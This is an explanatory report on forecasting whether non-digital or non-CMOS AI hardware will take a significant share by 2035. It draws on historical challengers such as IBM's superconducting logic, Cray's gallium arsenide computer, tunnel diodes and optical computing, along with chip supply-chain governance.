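# Forecasting alternative AI hardware from the record of past challengers to digital CMOS

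## What is being forecast, and what is digital CMOS?

Nearly every computer, from phones to the data centres that train artificial intelligence (AI) models, runs on digital CMOS. CMOS (complementary metal–oxide–semiconductor) is a way of building silicon chips from paired transistors, and digital CMOS uses those pairs to represent information as 0 or 1. Since the 1950s engineers have promoted many replacements, including circuits that work close to absolute zero, processors that compute with light and chips modelled on nerve cells, but none has taken over general computing. Several of the same ideas are now back as hardware for AI, and the record of the earlier attempts is evidence about how the new ones will do. Their prospects also matter to governments, some of which try to steer AI by restricting who can buy or make advanced digital chips.

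### The switch and the pair

A transistor is an electrically controlled switch. In the type that CMOS uses, the voltage on one terminal, the gate, controls whether current can flow between two others. An n-type transistor conducts when its gate voltage is high, and a p-type transistor conducts when its gate voltage is low. The simplest CMOS circuit, the inverter, has one transistor of each type, with their gates connected to the same input. The p-type transistor links the output to the power supply, and the n-type links it to ground. A high input turns the n-type on and the p-type off, so the output falls to ground and an input of 1 becomes an output of 0. A low input does the reverse. In both states one of the two transistors is off, so current has no path from the supply to ground and the circuit uses almost no power when it is not switching.

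C. T. Sah and Frank Wanlass of Fairchild presented this arrangement in a 1963 conference paper, according to the Computer History Museum's *1963*, though poor performance held back its early adoption. The low idle power eventually mattered more. Etiemble (2022), in *Technologies and Computing Paradigms*, names power as the key reason why CMOS and its relatives drove out the older bipolar transistors, whose circuits drew current constantly. He writes the power of a CMOS chip as the sum of two terms:

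P = V × I + α × C × V² × F

V is the supply voltage, and I is the current that leaks through switched-off transistors. In the second term, α is the share of the circuit that switches in each clock cycle, C is the capacitance that the switching charges, and F is the clock frequency.

For decades leakage was negligible, and engineers kept reducing switching power. Each generation cut a transistor's dimensions and voltage by about 30%. Delays fell by the same fraction, which allowed a clock about 40% faster, and the power per transistor still halved. Twice as many transistors fitted into the same area, so the whole chip got faster and drew no more power than before. This pattern, called Dennard scaling, lasted until the mid-2000s. Leakage then became substantial, and heat limited clock speed. Etiemble observes that chips ran at 3 GHz in 2008 and only at 5 to 6 GHz in 2022. Manufacturers still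 add transistors, but much of the extra performance now comes from running many processing units in parallel. Most challengers promise either less energy per operation or a much faster clock.

In digital CMOS, the digital representation matters as much as the transistor. A wire whose voltage is near the top of its range counts as 1, and a wire near the bottom counts as 0. Each gate pushes its output back to one end or the other, so small disturbances don't accumulate from step to step. Greater precision takes more wires, because 8 bits distinguish 256 values and 16 bits distinguish 65,536. It also makes circuits larger, and one that multiplies two 8-bit numbers needs more than a thousand transistors. An analog circuit represents a number directly as a voltage, a current or the brightness of a light beam. It can multiply with a handful of components, but any noise in the signal becomes an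 error in the answer.

### Why AI is mostly multiplying and adding

That trade is attractive for AI because most of a neural network's computation is multiplication and addition. A network consists of layers, and each output of a layer is a weighted sum of the layer's inputs, which takes N multiplications and N − 1 additions for N inputs. Training adjusts the weights, and each layer's weights form a matrix. Applying a matrix of 16,384 by 4,096 weights to a single input vector takes about 67 million multiplications and nearly as many additions. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* (Austin, Douglas and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025), treats a deep learning model as in effect a series of matrix multiplications.

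Measurements show that matrix multiplication makup nearly all of the arithmetic in AI models, but its share of the running time varies widely. *Data Movement Is All You Need* (2020) analysed one layer of the language model BERT during training. Multiplying matrices and similar arrays made up 99.80% of the operations but only 61.0% of the runtime, and moving data often took longer than computing on it. The share of runtime can be far higher on an ordinary processor. *Mitigating the Bandwidth Wall via Data-Streaming System-Accelerator Co-Design* (2026) puts it at 99% for an image-recognition model. Specialised chips lower the share because they speed up the multiplication. *Mutable Inference* (2026) tested commercial AI chips on attention, the step in which a model relates the words of a text to one another. The chips' matrix unit spent much of this step waiting for other calculations and was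 active for only 27% of the layer's running time.

Based on these figures, a better multiplier alone could make the BERT layer at most about 2.6 times faster. That is the speedup if a challenger did all the matrix products instantly and everything else took as long as before.

Memory speed sets a further limit. A modern AI chip is essentially a matrix-multiplication unit attached to a stack of fast memory called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). How To Scale Your Model uses the example of Google's TPU v5e, which can perform 197 trillion operations a second but load only 0.82 trillion bytes from memory in that time. Its arithmetic unit therefore sits idle part of the time unless the chip performs about 240 operations for every byte it loads.

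### Four families of challenger

Analog in-memory computing addresses the memory problem by multiplying inside the memory that stores the weights. Typically, each memory cell holds a weight as an electrical property such as conductance, the input arrives as a voltage, and the resulting currents add up on a shared wire. Circuits at the edges, called data converters, turn digital inputs into analog signals and the results back into digits. In-memory computing can also be digital. *TADA* (2026) describes a version that puts ordinary logic in the memory array and keeps exact integer arithmetic, and chips of that kind are still digital CMOS.

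Photonic computing does arithmetic with light, for example by encoding one number in the strength of a beam and another in how much of the beam a component lets through. It is easily confused with optical interconnect, which carries data between electronic chips as light while the chips still compute digitally.

Superconducting logic replaces the transistor with the Josephson junction, a switch made from materials that lose all electrical resistance when cooled to a few degrees above absolute zero. An MIT course page lists clock rates of around 100 GHz for one type of superconducting logic and extremely low energy use for another.

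Neuromorphic hardware is modeled on nerve cells. Many designs communicate in brief pulses and compute only when a pulse arrives, which saves energy if most of the network is inactive. Some designs use analog circuits for the neurons, and others are fully digital.

Some challengers, such as superconducting circuits and chips made of gallium arsenide, change the physical device. Gallium arsenide is a semiconductor in which electrons move faster than in silicon. Superconducting logic still implements regular Boolean logic, with bits that are zero or one, according to the MIT page. Its programmers could therefore in principle keep using much of what they know, but its manufacturers have to build a new industry and catch up with silicon's enormous transistor counts.

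Analog in-memory chips and much neuromorphic hardware keep the CMOS factory but give up digital arithmetic. CMOS production lines already make analog parts such as image sensors and data converters, as WikiChip records, so these challengers can use a mature industry. Their difficulties are accuracy, the overhead of converting between analog and digital signals, and software written for exact numbers. Photonic computing doesn't use transistors to multiply, and most photonic AI designs also give up digital arithmetic, but their makers can still use much of silicon manufacturing.

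### Who makes the chips

Digital AI chips pass through a narrow supply chain. Companies such as NVIDIA design the chips but rely on other companies' fabs, or semiconductor factories, to make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC usually makes the most advanced ones. Fabs use light to print circuits onto silicon in layers. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines print coarser patterns. The finished processor then needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory, another specialised product.

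*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) puts NVIDIA's share of data-centre GPU design above 90%. GPUs are chips originally designed for graphics, and most AI runs on them. In 2020 TSMC had about 90% of contract manufacturing at the 10-nanometre generation and below, and Samsung had the rest. These shares are several years old, but the reason for them remains. Each generation of fab costs far more than the last, and Etiemble notes that by 2021 only TSMC and Samsung could make the newest chips.

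Such concentration creates chokepoints, steps with so few suppliers that a government can restrict access by controlling a handful of companies. Sastry and colleagues argue that chips also suit regulation in other ways. A seller can withhold a physical object much more easily than data or algorithms. Large AI projects are hard to hide because they use thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, and officials can measure computing power. However, the same paper reports that some analysts think a determined producer could make high-end chips without EUV, at a significant loss of efficiency. It also lists hardware progress among the things that could weaken policies that rely on controlling chips. A challenger that needed no advanced fab would be an extreme case of that progress.

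### Forecasting from other people's failures

A forecaster can estimate whether an alternative to digital CMOS will arrive by studying its physics, prototypes and funding, or by looking at what happened to similar technologies. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky drew this distinction in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report for the US defence research agency. They called the two methods the internal and external approaches, which were later named the "inside view" and "outside view". The set of similar cases is the reference class, and the share of them that ended in a given way is the base rate.

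Kahneman had seen the difference himself. In 1976 he was on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, and its members guessed that they needed another 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had fared. The expert replied that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in under seven years. He had already known this when he gave a short estimate along with the rest. The team continued anyway and took about eight years. Kahneman and Dan Lovallo told the story in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), and *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes it at length.

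Kahneman and Tversky's procedure also uses the details of the case. It starts from the average of the reference class and moves towards the expert's own estimate, by an amount that depends on how well such estimates have predicted outcomes. In their example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when similar books average 4,000. If the publisher correctly picks the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time, that corresponds to a predictive accuracy of 0.6 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). The corrected forecast is then 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000), or 8,800. For an event that either happens or does not, the base rate replaces the average. Nobody has a long enough record of computing hardware forecasts to calculate this accuracy, so the size of the adjustment here has to be a judgement.

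Choosing the reference class also takes judgement. A broader class supplies more cases but matches the new one less closely, and Kahneman and Tversky offer no formula for making the choice. They also concede that their procedure will rarely predict an exceptional outcome, which a successor to digital CMOS would be. They answer that a fallible forecaster who tries to catch the exceptions will also predict many that never happen. That is a sound answer for someone making many forecasts, but less so for a government that could suffer badly from missing a single exception, which is a reason to state a probability and not just a verdict. They also acknowledged that nobody had yet systematically tested the procedures they recommended.

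### The outcomes and the target

Counting past cases requires fixed categories, and a challenger can end in one of four ways:

- Abandoned before sale: its developers stop work before any customer can buy a product.
- Sold and withdrawn: a product reaches customers, but sales end without the technology having secured a lasting use.
- Lasting niche: customers keep buying it for a particular purpose while the older technology keeps the main market. Circuits with more than two signal levels are an example. Etiemble finds their one significant use in flash memory, where compactness makes up for slow access.
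- Displacement: the challenger takes over the main use of the technology it competes with.

The forecast is about a hardware shift, which is a smaller change than displacement. A hardware shift occurs if, in any one year through 2035, non-digital or non-CMOS processors do at least 10% of the computing done by AI hardware newly installed worldwide that year. The 10% threshold is this reference's own choice, meant to be well above a typical niche and high enough that a government watching only digital chips would miss a sizeable part of new AI capacity. A challenger could reach it while digital CMOS kept 90% of the market, so a hardware shift is easier to achieve than displacement, and the base rate for displacement alone would understate its probability.

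Several developments that the press may present as the end of conventional chips do not count towards the 10%. These include optical interconnect, digital computing in memory, and fully digital neuromorphic chips from CMOS fabs. New transistor shapes, such as the vertical design that IBM and Samsung announced in 2021, also do not count, because they extend CMOS. In a processor that mixes digital and analog or optical parts, only the work of the analog or optical parts counts.

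## Why did IBM's superconducting logic and Cray's gallium arsenide computer fail?

The records of two challengers are detailed enough that we can trace what their backers expected from year to year. IBM worked on superconducting logic from 1955 to 1983, with one short break. Seymour Cray, who had designed the world's fastest computers for decades, spent his last years in business on a computer with gallium arsenide chips. Both were serious attempts, run by experienced engineers who built working circuits.

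### The cryotron

In 1955 Dudley Buck of MIT presented a superconducting switch called the cryotron. He wound a niobium wire around a short tantalum wire and cooled both until they lost all electrical resistance. A current in the niobium coil produced a magnetic field that restored the tantalum's resistance, so one current could turn another on and off, as in a transistor.

The idea looked reasonable at the time. In their history *Superconductivity at IBM*, the IBM researchers Gallagher, Harris and Ketchen (2012) recall that transistors were then too unreliable for memory and that the company was already trying at least seven other ways to store data. The IBM physicist Richard Garwin predicted a cryogenic memory that would hold 300 million bits per cubic foot and have a cycle time of 10 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). By the end of 1956 about 100 people were working on the project.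 The US National Security Agency (NSA), which wanted computers a thousand times faster, devoted 85% of the second phase of its Project Lightning to cryogenic technology.

IBM's cryotron hardware fell far short of its goals. Under Project Lightning, IBM put 135 cryotrons on a chip that stored 40 bits, but the insulating films were unreliable and the share of working circuits varied erratically. In 1962 its researchers also found that single cryotrons switched up to 100 times more slowly than expected, because the metal absorbs heat as it stops superconducting and the boundary between the superconducting and normal regions moves slowly. IBM then gave up on cryotron logic and tried to make cheap memory instead. It ended that work in early 1965, when the projections for cryotron memory no longer looked better than those for magnetic memory.

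Competition from silicon ended superconducting work at General Electric. *Between research and development* (Mody, 2016), a history of IBM's superconducting work, reports that by 1961 General Electric had a cryotron memory circuit at least as sophisticated as some silicon circuits of the day. The company gave up about a year later. One participant recalled that he could see the work would end once he understood that large arrays of silicon circuits would work at room temperature.

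### IBM tries a faster switch

A new device solved the cryotron's speed problem. In 1962 Brian Josephson, a graduate student at Cambridge, predicted that pairs of electrons could cross a very thin insulating barrier between two superconductors without resistance. This structure, called a Josephson junction, has no voltage across it until the current exceeds a critical value. The voltage then jumps to a few millivolts, and a small magnetic field can trigger the jump. The two states can represent 0 and 1.

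Juri Matisoo of IBM started work on the Josephson effect in 1964, using equipment left over from the cryotron project. In April 1965 he described a logic device in an internal invention disclosure, and a year later he demonstrated switching in under a nanosecond. Wilhelm Anacker, a manager who had advised him to avoid the word "cryotron", then built a research programme around the result.

Josephson logic was attractive for more than its speed. Hayakawa, who headed a Japanese government laboratory's superconducting computer project, wrote in *Josephson computer technology* (1986) that signals travelling along wires took up more than 40% of a conventional computer's cycle time. Engineers could shorten the wires by packing the circuits more closely, but heat limited how far they could go. A Josephson gate used about a thousandth of the power of a semiconductor gate, and superconducting wires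 carried fast signals almost without loss.

Even the IBM physicist Robert Keyes, who later became known for dismissing rivals to the transistor, wrote in 1975 that Josephson devices seemed the most likely route to a much larger and faster computer. In June 1978 Physics Today reported that Matisoo hoped for computers 10 to 50 times as fast as the fastest IBM machine on sale. Anacker expected semiconductors to improve in the meantime but thought heat would make further improvement increasingly difficult.

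In late 1972 the NSA, hoping for a machine fast enough to break Soviet codes, agreed to pay about a quarter of the costs of IBM's Josephson programme. In 1977 IBM's research director, Ralph Gomory, expanded the programme to find out whether a Josephson computer could be a commercial product. It peaked in the early 1980s at about 125 people and $20 million a year, which Mody equates to more than $50 million in 2016. AT&T and Sperry ran projects about a tenth of the size, mainly in case IBM succeeded.

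### The 1980 study and the vote

By 1980 IBM's management wanted a formal comparison of Josephson logic with silicon and gave the job to Emerson Pugh, a physicist with experience in product development. For this "extendability study," his committee had to predict how far the bipolar silicon logic in IBM's large computers would improve over the next 15 years and whether Josephson logic could improve fast enough to overtake it.

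The committee estimated that a Josephson chip could someday be three to six times as fast as a bipolar chip that used the same power. This was far less than people had hoped for in 1978, and much of the drop came from a change in what Josephson technology was compared with. Matisoo had compared a future Josephson computer with a computer already on sale, while Pugh's committee compared it with the silicon it would have to compete with. The committee also found that engineers had shrunk silicon circuits further than anyone had hoped without crippling heat problems, which weakened the main argument for switching.

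The Josephson team and the NSA did not think the estimate required them to stop, but silicon specialists disagreed. One of them, Robert Gunther-Mohr, wrote to Gomory that the advantage was at most threefold and did not justify the effort unless the programme changed significantly. At the end of 1980, 12 of the 15 members of a task force voted to cancel the programme.

Joseph Logue, who had helped bring first transistors and then integrated circuits into IBM's products, was one of the three who voted to continue. He thought the programme's managers had run it so badly that nobody could tell whether the management or the technology was at fault. Gomory continued the programme with Logue as its new director and two years to find out whether the technology would work.

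### Punch-through and the missing memory

Logue inherited two problems that faster switches could not solve. The first was punch-through, a failure in resetting the gates. Once one of IBM's Josephson gates had jumped to the voltage state, it stayed there until the supply current fell almost to zero. IBM therefore powered its chips with alternating current, so that all the gates would reset together when the current passed through zero at the end of each cycle. Occasionally a gate failed to reset and went straight into the voltage state of the opposite polarity, which corrupted the next calculation.

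Gallagher and colleagues explain this with a ball on a corrugated board, where the tilt of the board represents the supply current. A ball resting in a groove is a gate at zero voltage, and a ball rolling downhill is a gate in the voltage state. When the tilt reverses, the ball should come to rest in a groove, but it may pause near the top of a ridge just long enough for the tilt to build up in the other direction, and then roll on.

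A slower reversal makes this less likely, but it takes time away from computing. If a cycle lasts T and the reversal takes τ, the share of the cycle left for logic is:

D = (T − τ) / T

If the reversal takes 0.5 nanoseconds, it leaves 75% of a 2-nanosecond cycle for logic but only 50% of a 1-nanosecond cycle. Two Bell Labs researchers discovered punch-through in 1971 and predicted that it would never occur below a certain rate of reversal. Later work at Berkeley and IBM showed instead that its probability falls exponentially as the reversal slows but never reaches zero, and an IBM experiment confirmed this pattern in 1982. IBM's engineers could hardly see how a practical machine would get much below a 1-nanosecond cycle, even though their gates could switch in 13 picoseconds (trillionths of a second).

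Memory was the other problem. A fast processor needs a cache, a small memory that can keep up with it, and IBM's goal was a chip that stored about 4,000 bits and could deliver one in a nanosecond. Each bit was a current circulating in a superconducting loop. The magnetic flux through such a loop comes only in whole multiples of a fixed amount, the flux quantum, so storing a single quantum requires the loop's inductance multiplied by its current to be roughly

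L × I ≈ Φ₀ = 2.07 millivolt-picoseconds

When engineers shrink the junctions, the current falls, so the inductance has to rise and the loop needs more room relative to everything else. The design also left very little margin for manufacturing variations. Teams in New York and Zurich worked on the cache until the end and never produced a robust design.

Heat was also a long-term problem. Random thermal motion can flip a junction if its critical current is too small, and at the temperature of liquid helium the practical minimum was about 100 microamperes. A CMOS transistor under Dennard scaling uses less current as it shrinks, but a Josephson gate already at this minimum could not, so heat per unit area would have risen as the circuits got smaller.

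Much else in IBM's project went well. In the early 1980s IBM built a test system from several chips that ran with a 3.7-nanosecond cycle, close to its target, although a length of wire substituted for the missing cache. A pilot production line in East Fishkill, New York, met most of its objectives by mid-1983. The thin barriers could be made precisely enough for computer chips, which critics had long said was impossible.

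Pugh then repeated his study and this time reached a clear conclusion. Josephson technology looked less certain to work than it had in 1980, and fixing punch-through would require compromises that made it slower. Gallagher and colleagues put its expected advantage over bipolar silicon at about threefold when the first machine went on sale, and thought the advantage would probably shrink after that. IBM cancelled the programme on 23 September 1983, and Sperry ended its own at about the same time.

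### Japan continues without IBM

IBM's decision left open whether other versions of the technology could succeed. Most of its circuits used lead alloys, which changed during storage at room temperature and could short-circuit after repeated cooling and warming. Niobium is much tougher, but the team under Anacker had put off choosing between the two for long periods. Japan's government funded a Josephson programme from 1981 to 1989. According to the trade publication Tech Monitor, NEC worked on memory, Fujitsu and Hitachi on logic, and the government's Electrotechnical Laboratory on the parts for a complete computer.

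The Japanese teams switched to niobium and its compounds and made progress on both of IBM's problems. Hayakawa's group tested a design with two overlapping power supplies, which gave gates more time to reset without slowing the calculation. In 1988 Fujitsu demonstrated a simple processor that ran at 1.1 GHz and a memory of about 4,000 bits. Tech Monitor reported that NEC had built a memory chip of about 1,000 bits with an access time of 570 picoseconds, and that the Electrotechnical Laboratory claimed a complete four-chip computer that executed a billion instructions a second.

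By then IBM had made a bipolar silicon cache chip of about 5,000 bits, with an access time of under a nanosecond at room temperature. That met the goal the Josephson programme had failed to reach. Mody concludes that the Japanese effort ended as IBM's had, because silicon had progressed too fast to catch. A few years later, *Toward the Realization of a Josephson Computer*, published in *Science*, still reported that niobium circuits were faster and used less power than any available semiconductor circuit, but the next step it described was still to design a small special-purpose computer. According to R&D World, the US intelligence research agency IARPA later started another superconducting programme.

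### Cray's gallium arsenide computer

Gallium arsenide circuits could switch faster than silicon ones and needed no extreme cold. A logic circuit switches when a transistor has charged or drained the wires and gates connected to it. Electrons move faster in gallium arsenide than in silicon (they have higher mobility), so its transistors deliver more current at the same voltage and charge or drain those wires and gates sooner.

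Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Silicon's Speedier Cousins* (1989) reported that electrons were about five times as mobile in gallium arsenide as in silicon, and that gallium arsenide could handle the same data traffic with about a sixth of the power. The US defence research agency DARPA was paying contractors to install digital gallium arsenide chips in 11 weapon systems, and the market research firm Dataquest expected sales of such chips to grow from $127 million in 1989 to $656 million in 1993. The drawbacks were also well known. Manufacturers still made the chips on wafers three or four inches across, while the silicon industry had long used five-inch wafers, which have nearly three times the area of a three-inch one. Cray told a conference in 1988 that handling the uneven material was "like working with potatoes".

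Cray had started on the Cray-3 in 1985, expecting gallium arsenide to be ready for production by 1988 or 1989. *Cray-3 and Cray-4 Range*, a collection of documents and recollections about the machines, records that he aimed for 12 times the speed of his previous computer, the Cray-2. Only a factor of three was to come from gallium arsenide, and the rest from using four times as many processors. Cray also wanted the whole machine to fit into a one-foot cube, because at these speeds the time signals take to travel through wires matters. Robots had to stack and bond some 200,000 chips, and automating this work was the project's largest problem.

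The Cray-3 fell nearly two years behind schedule, partly because of its packaging and partly because the project moved from Wisconsin to Colorado. In 1989 Cray's company, Cray Research, decided it could not afford both the Cray-3 and its other design, the silicon-based C90. It chose the C90 and spun off Cray's project as Cray Computer Corporation, with a facility, equipment and an $85 million note. Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, had agreed to buy the first machine but withdrew in 1991.

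The only Cray-3 delivered went to the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in Colorado on 24 May 1993. It was on loan for testing, and NCAR never paid for it. NCAR's *CCC Cray-3* records a clock of 480 MHz, the fastest of any supercomputer at the time and very close to Cray's target. Climate simulations exposed an error in the square-root circuit, which gave a wrong answer for one in every 64,000 or so inputs, and the company fixed it within three months. The chips worked, but the machine had only four processors, a quarter of the planned number and the same as a Cray-2. By Cray's own breakdown, it should have been about three times as fast as the Cray-2, which had gone into production eight years earlier.

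In March 1995, after spending more than $200 million, Cray Computer Corporation failed to raise another $20 million and filed for bankruptcy. The Los Angeles Times report *Supercomputer Genius Hits Snag* attributes the failure to extremely expensive components, a tiny market for machines that cost tens of millions of dollars, and reduced Pentagon funding for experimental computers. Buyers were also turning to machines that combined hundreds or thousands of cheap, off-the-shelf microprocessors. Two other supercomputer makers had recently gone bankrupt, so gallium arsenide does not fully explain the failure.

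IBM's programme belongs under "abandoned before sale". The Cray-3 falls between that category and "sold and withdrawn", because customers could order one but nobody paid for one.

### Why the advantages disappeared

Both technologies had a large advantage over silicon in the device but only a small one in the complete computer. IBM's Josephson gates switched in 13 picoseconds, but the planned machine would have had a cycle time of around a nanosecond and no working cache. Gallium arsenide had five times silicon's mobility but gave only a threefold gain in speed, and the Cray-3 still relied on silicon for its memory.

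The main competitor also changed, from bipolar silicon to CMOS. IBM compared Josephson logic with bipolar silicon, and in 1989 the makers of gallium arsenide chips also saw fast bipolar logic as their main rival. In the early 1990s IBM moved its own products from bipolar chips to the type of transistor that CMOS uses, and the cheap microprocessors that undercut Cray were mostly CMOS. A Josephson computer that beat bipolar silicon in 1985 would have had to compete with CMOS within ten years, and nobody in either project seems to have planned for that.

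Sales of each generation of silicon chips also helped to fund the next. Gallagher and colleagues list this "financially self-sustaining advance" first among IBM's reasons for stopping. The challengers depended on money from a parent company, investors or the government. The computer designer Gordon Bell said of Cray, "You have to make all the inventions yourself and fund them yourself." The challengers' funding was also far below what companies now spend on AI hardware.

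That burden was heaviest because neither project could sell its technology one component at a time. IBM's processor and main memories had to share one cryogenic vessel, so IBM needed a whole system before it could sell anything. Gallium arsenide did better where engineers could replace individual components. By 1989 they were starting to use it in the analog radar modules of a new US fighter aircraft.

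### Would better management have changed the result?

Logue complained that many of the programme's 50 PhDs cared more about publishing papers than building a product. Most of the veterans Mody spoke to rejected this description, although they admitted that basic design choices had stayed open for too long. Garwin had made a similar complaint about the cryotron project, saying that his successor spent too much effort on interesting physics.

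The two years under Logue were close to a test of his view, because he gave priority to manufacturing. Manufacturing improved, but the cache still failed and the expected advantage over silicon did not recover. All the veterans Mody interviewed now accept that IBM was right to cancel, though they disagree on whether memory, punch-through or silicon's progress was the decisive reason. Japan's effort was a second test, with different managers and a better material, and it ended the same way.

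Both tests, however, came after silicon had made much of its progress. If IBM had settled on niobium and fixed its designs in the early 1970s, it might have sold some very fast machines to customers such as the NSA. The limit on the current would still have held the technology back as circuits shrank. Gallagher and colleagues note that bipolar silicon had the same weakness and lost its place in fast computers about ten years later. With better management, Josephson logic could therefore have won a niche, but it probably would not have displaced silicon.

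Bad luck is a better explanation for Cray's failure than for IBM's, because Cray's hardware worked. If the Cray-3 had arrived on time, it might have reached Livermore before the laboratory changed its mind and before the end of the Cold War reduced military budgets. A former insider quoted in *Cray-3 and Cray-4 Range* claims that the company would have sold a couple of its next model, the Cray-4, if it had survived another month or so. That is plausible, since working prototypes were already running customers' test programs. Those sales might have saved the company for a while, but they would not have made gallium arsenide cheap enough to compete with microprocessors.

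## What became of optical computers, analog neural chips and the proposed successors to the transistor?

IBM invested in superconductors and Cray in gallium arsenide. Other organisations tried quantum tunnelling, light, analog arithmetic and electron spin. The projects ended for three reasons, often combined: the device had a physical flaw, silicon improved faster than the backers expected, or the sponsor lost interest.

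### Tunnel diode logic

In June 1958 Leo Esaki of Sony described a diode in which, over part of its range, the current falls as the voltage rises. In this device, called the Esaki or tunnel diode, electrons cross a very thin barrier by quantum tunnelling, which is extremely fast. William Shockley, one of the inventors of the transistor, chaired the session and predicted that computers would use the diode widely, according to the Computer History Museum's *1958*. Two years later, Electronic Design's *Wide Application of Esaki Diode Near* reported that 10 of the 43 papers at a Philadelphia conference of more than 3,100 engineers and physicists dealt with it. At RCA, Rajchman (1962) estimated in *Computer Memories* that tunnel-diode memories could reach a cycle time of 15 nanoseconds, while magnetic memories of about 4,000 words would get no faster than about 100 nanoseconds.

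A logic circuit put the diode in series with a resistor. Because of the dip in the diode's current, the pair has two stable states, which can stand for 0 and 1. The circuit stays in the first state with its current just below the diode's peak. An input pulse lifts the current over the peak, and the circuit switches to the second state.

In *Component Variability as a Limit in Digital Electronics* (2007), Robert Keyes of IBM explained why this diode circuit did not suit a computer. The diode has only two terminals, so its output can disturb its own input. An input pulse can't switch the circuit back, so every gate needs a separate reset, and the circuit can't turn a 1 into a 0. The circuit also depends on knowing each diode's peak current, but one attempt to make suitable diodes in the 1960s produced peak currents that varied in a ratio of 2 to 3.

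Suppose the weakest diode in a machine switches at 2 milliamperes and the strongest at 3. The waiting current has to stay below 2 milliamperes, or the weakest diode will switch by itself, so an input pulse needs more than 1 milliampere to be sure of switching the strongest. When the weakest diode switches, it frees less than 2 milliamperes, which isn't enough to drive two of the strongest. Useful circuits need each logic gate to drive several others. A transistor tolerates such variation because its gain is high enough that a small change in gate voltage connects the output firmly to the supply or to ground, whatever its exact threshold.

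The NSA's Project Lightning, which also paid for IBM's cryotrons, supported RCA's work on tunnel diodes. The project's goal was a clock of 1,000 megacycles, or 1 GHz, when production machines ran at about one megacycle. During the second phase, Campaigne noted in *Lightning*, an account for NSA readers, that better transistors might also reach the goal. He wrote that the agency already saw three other routes and was "leaving that one to be explored by others". Its reason was that other sponsors, mainly the Nike-Zeus missile programme, were already paying for fast transistors.

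In *The LIGHTNING Program*, a review from the project's last months, Wigington judged that the project's techniques together had come within a factor of 2 to 5 of its goals. His figures show a larger shortfall for memory. Electrical pulses were as fast as planned, but a memory of useful size had a cycle time of 170 to 200 nanoseconds, compared with a goal of 10 to 20.

By 1969 most hopes of using tunnel diodes in computers had gone. Electronics World's *Tunnel Diodes* (1969) attributes this to the rapid progress of transistors and above all of integrated circuits. Manufacturers sold $4.5 million worth of tunnel diodes in 1968, mostly for microwave amplifiers and oscillators, and one such amplifier flew on the INTELSAT-V communications satellite. Because tunnel diodes have only two terminals, the amplifier needed a large, heavy isolator to separate input from output. Gallium arsenide transistors,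 which have three terminals, later replaced tunnel diodes in this role, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan.

Tunnel-diode logic never got past prototypes, though the diode itself found a lasting niche. Keyes attributes the failure to the device's sensitivity to manufacturing errors, while the trade press attributed it to competition from silicon. Both were right, because such a sensitive gate needed a large speed advantage to win, and integrated circuits removed that advantage. Keyes's explanation accounts better for what came later, since resonant tunnelling devices, a newer relative of the tunnel diode, attracted heavy investment and met the same limits. He also applies it to Josephson logic, where it fits the narrow margins of IBM's memory cells but leaves out punch-through.

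### Digital optical computers

Two beams of light pass through each other without effect, so an optical logic gate needs a material in which one beam changes how much of another gets through. In 1986 David Miller of AT&T's Bell Labs made a very small switch of this kind, and Time's *Harnessing The Speed of Light* credited it with reviving a field that had faded into obscurity. Its thin semiconductor layers absorb more or less light depending on the voltage across them, and the light they absorb produces a current that changes the voltage. Bell Labs connected two such switches so that one let light through while the other blocked it, which allowed the pair to store a bit. Weak beams set the pair and stronger beams then read it, so its output was bright enough to set the next pair.

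Alan Huang's group at Bell Labs spent five years building a processor from these devices, using lasers, lenses and mirrors instead of wires, and demonstrated it in January 1990. *AT&T Launches Optical Processing Prototype* (Copeland, 1990) reported a prediction that such a machine might handle 1,000 times more information than conventional chips. Bell Labs scientists told the Los Angeles Times (1990) that the device was rudimentary and years away from practical use.

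The laboratory's own figures show how far it had to go. Its February 1990 status report, *Optical Digital Computers* (1990), describes four arrays of 6 by 8 devices, 192 in all. Intel's main processor of the time had 1.2 million transistors. Bell Labs had pushed single gates to 2 GHz, but this took so much laser power that it could not drive a large array at that speed. Total laser power is roughly

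P = E × N × F

where E is the light energy needed to switch one device, N the number of devices and F the clock frequency. The next planned array, 64 by 32, had 2,048 devices, so it needed more than 40 times the power of a 6-by-8 array at the same speed unless E fell.

Later in 1990 AT&T etched the mirrors and lenses into a quartz disk an inch across. According to Tech Monitor, the company expected to use such devices first in the parts of supercomputers where speed mattered most. *Optical Computers a Dream or Reality*, an article in the popular magazine The Fountain, reported a target for 2000 of 1,000 input and output channels, each carrying a gigabit a second. Desmond Smith of Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh claimed that he had already published as much as 70% of what AT&T was announcing. Another group, Harry Jordan, Vincent Heuring and Robert Feuerstein, described an "all-optical,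 stored program, digital computer" in a paper listed by researchr.

Optical computing had unusually outspoken critics. Time reported that a third of one audience walked out when Huang lectured on his plans. At another talk, Stuart Personick, a vice president of the telephone research company Bellcore, said that Huang was either stupid or misleading his listeners, according to The Scientist's *Alan Huang Lights Up Bell's Computers*. The critics were right about the general-purpose optical computer, which nobody ever sold, so digital optical computing belongs under "abandoned before sale".

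The main obstacle to optical computers was physical, because Miller's switch still turned light into electricity and back. Malone (1996) warned in *Beyond Semiconductors* that this conversion would bring back many of the old electrical problems. The optical machine also had to catch up with silicon chips that were gaining transistors every year. Light did have an advantage in moving data, and Bell Labs researchers later attached the same kind of device to silicon chips as an optical interconnect.

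### Analog neural chips

Analog neural chips were meant to take over one job from digital chips, the multiplying and adding in neural networks, which had become popular again in the 1980s. The best-known product is Intel's ETANN (electrically trainable analog neural network), announced in 1989. It was an early example of analog in-memory computing, storing each weight as charge on a pair of floating gates, the insulated electrodes that also hold data in flash memory. Currents added up on shared wires, and a circuit at the end of each wire converted the total into the output of one artificial neuron. The chip had 64 neurons and about 10,000 weights and calculated all the products at once.

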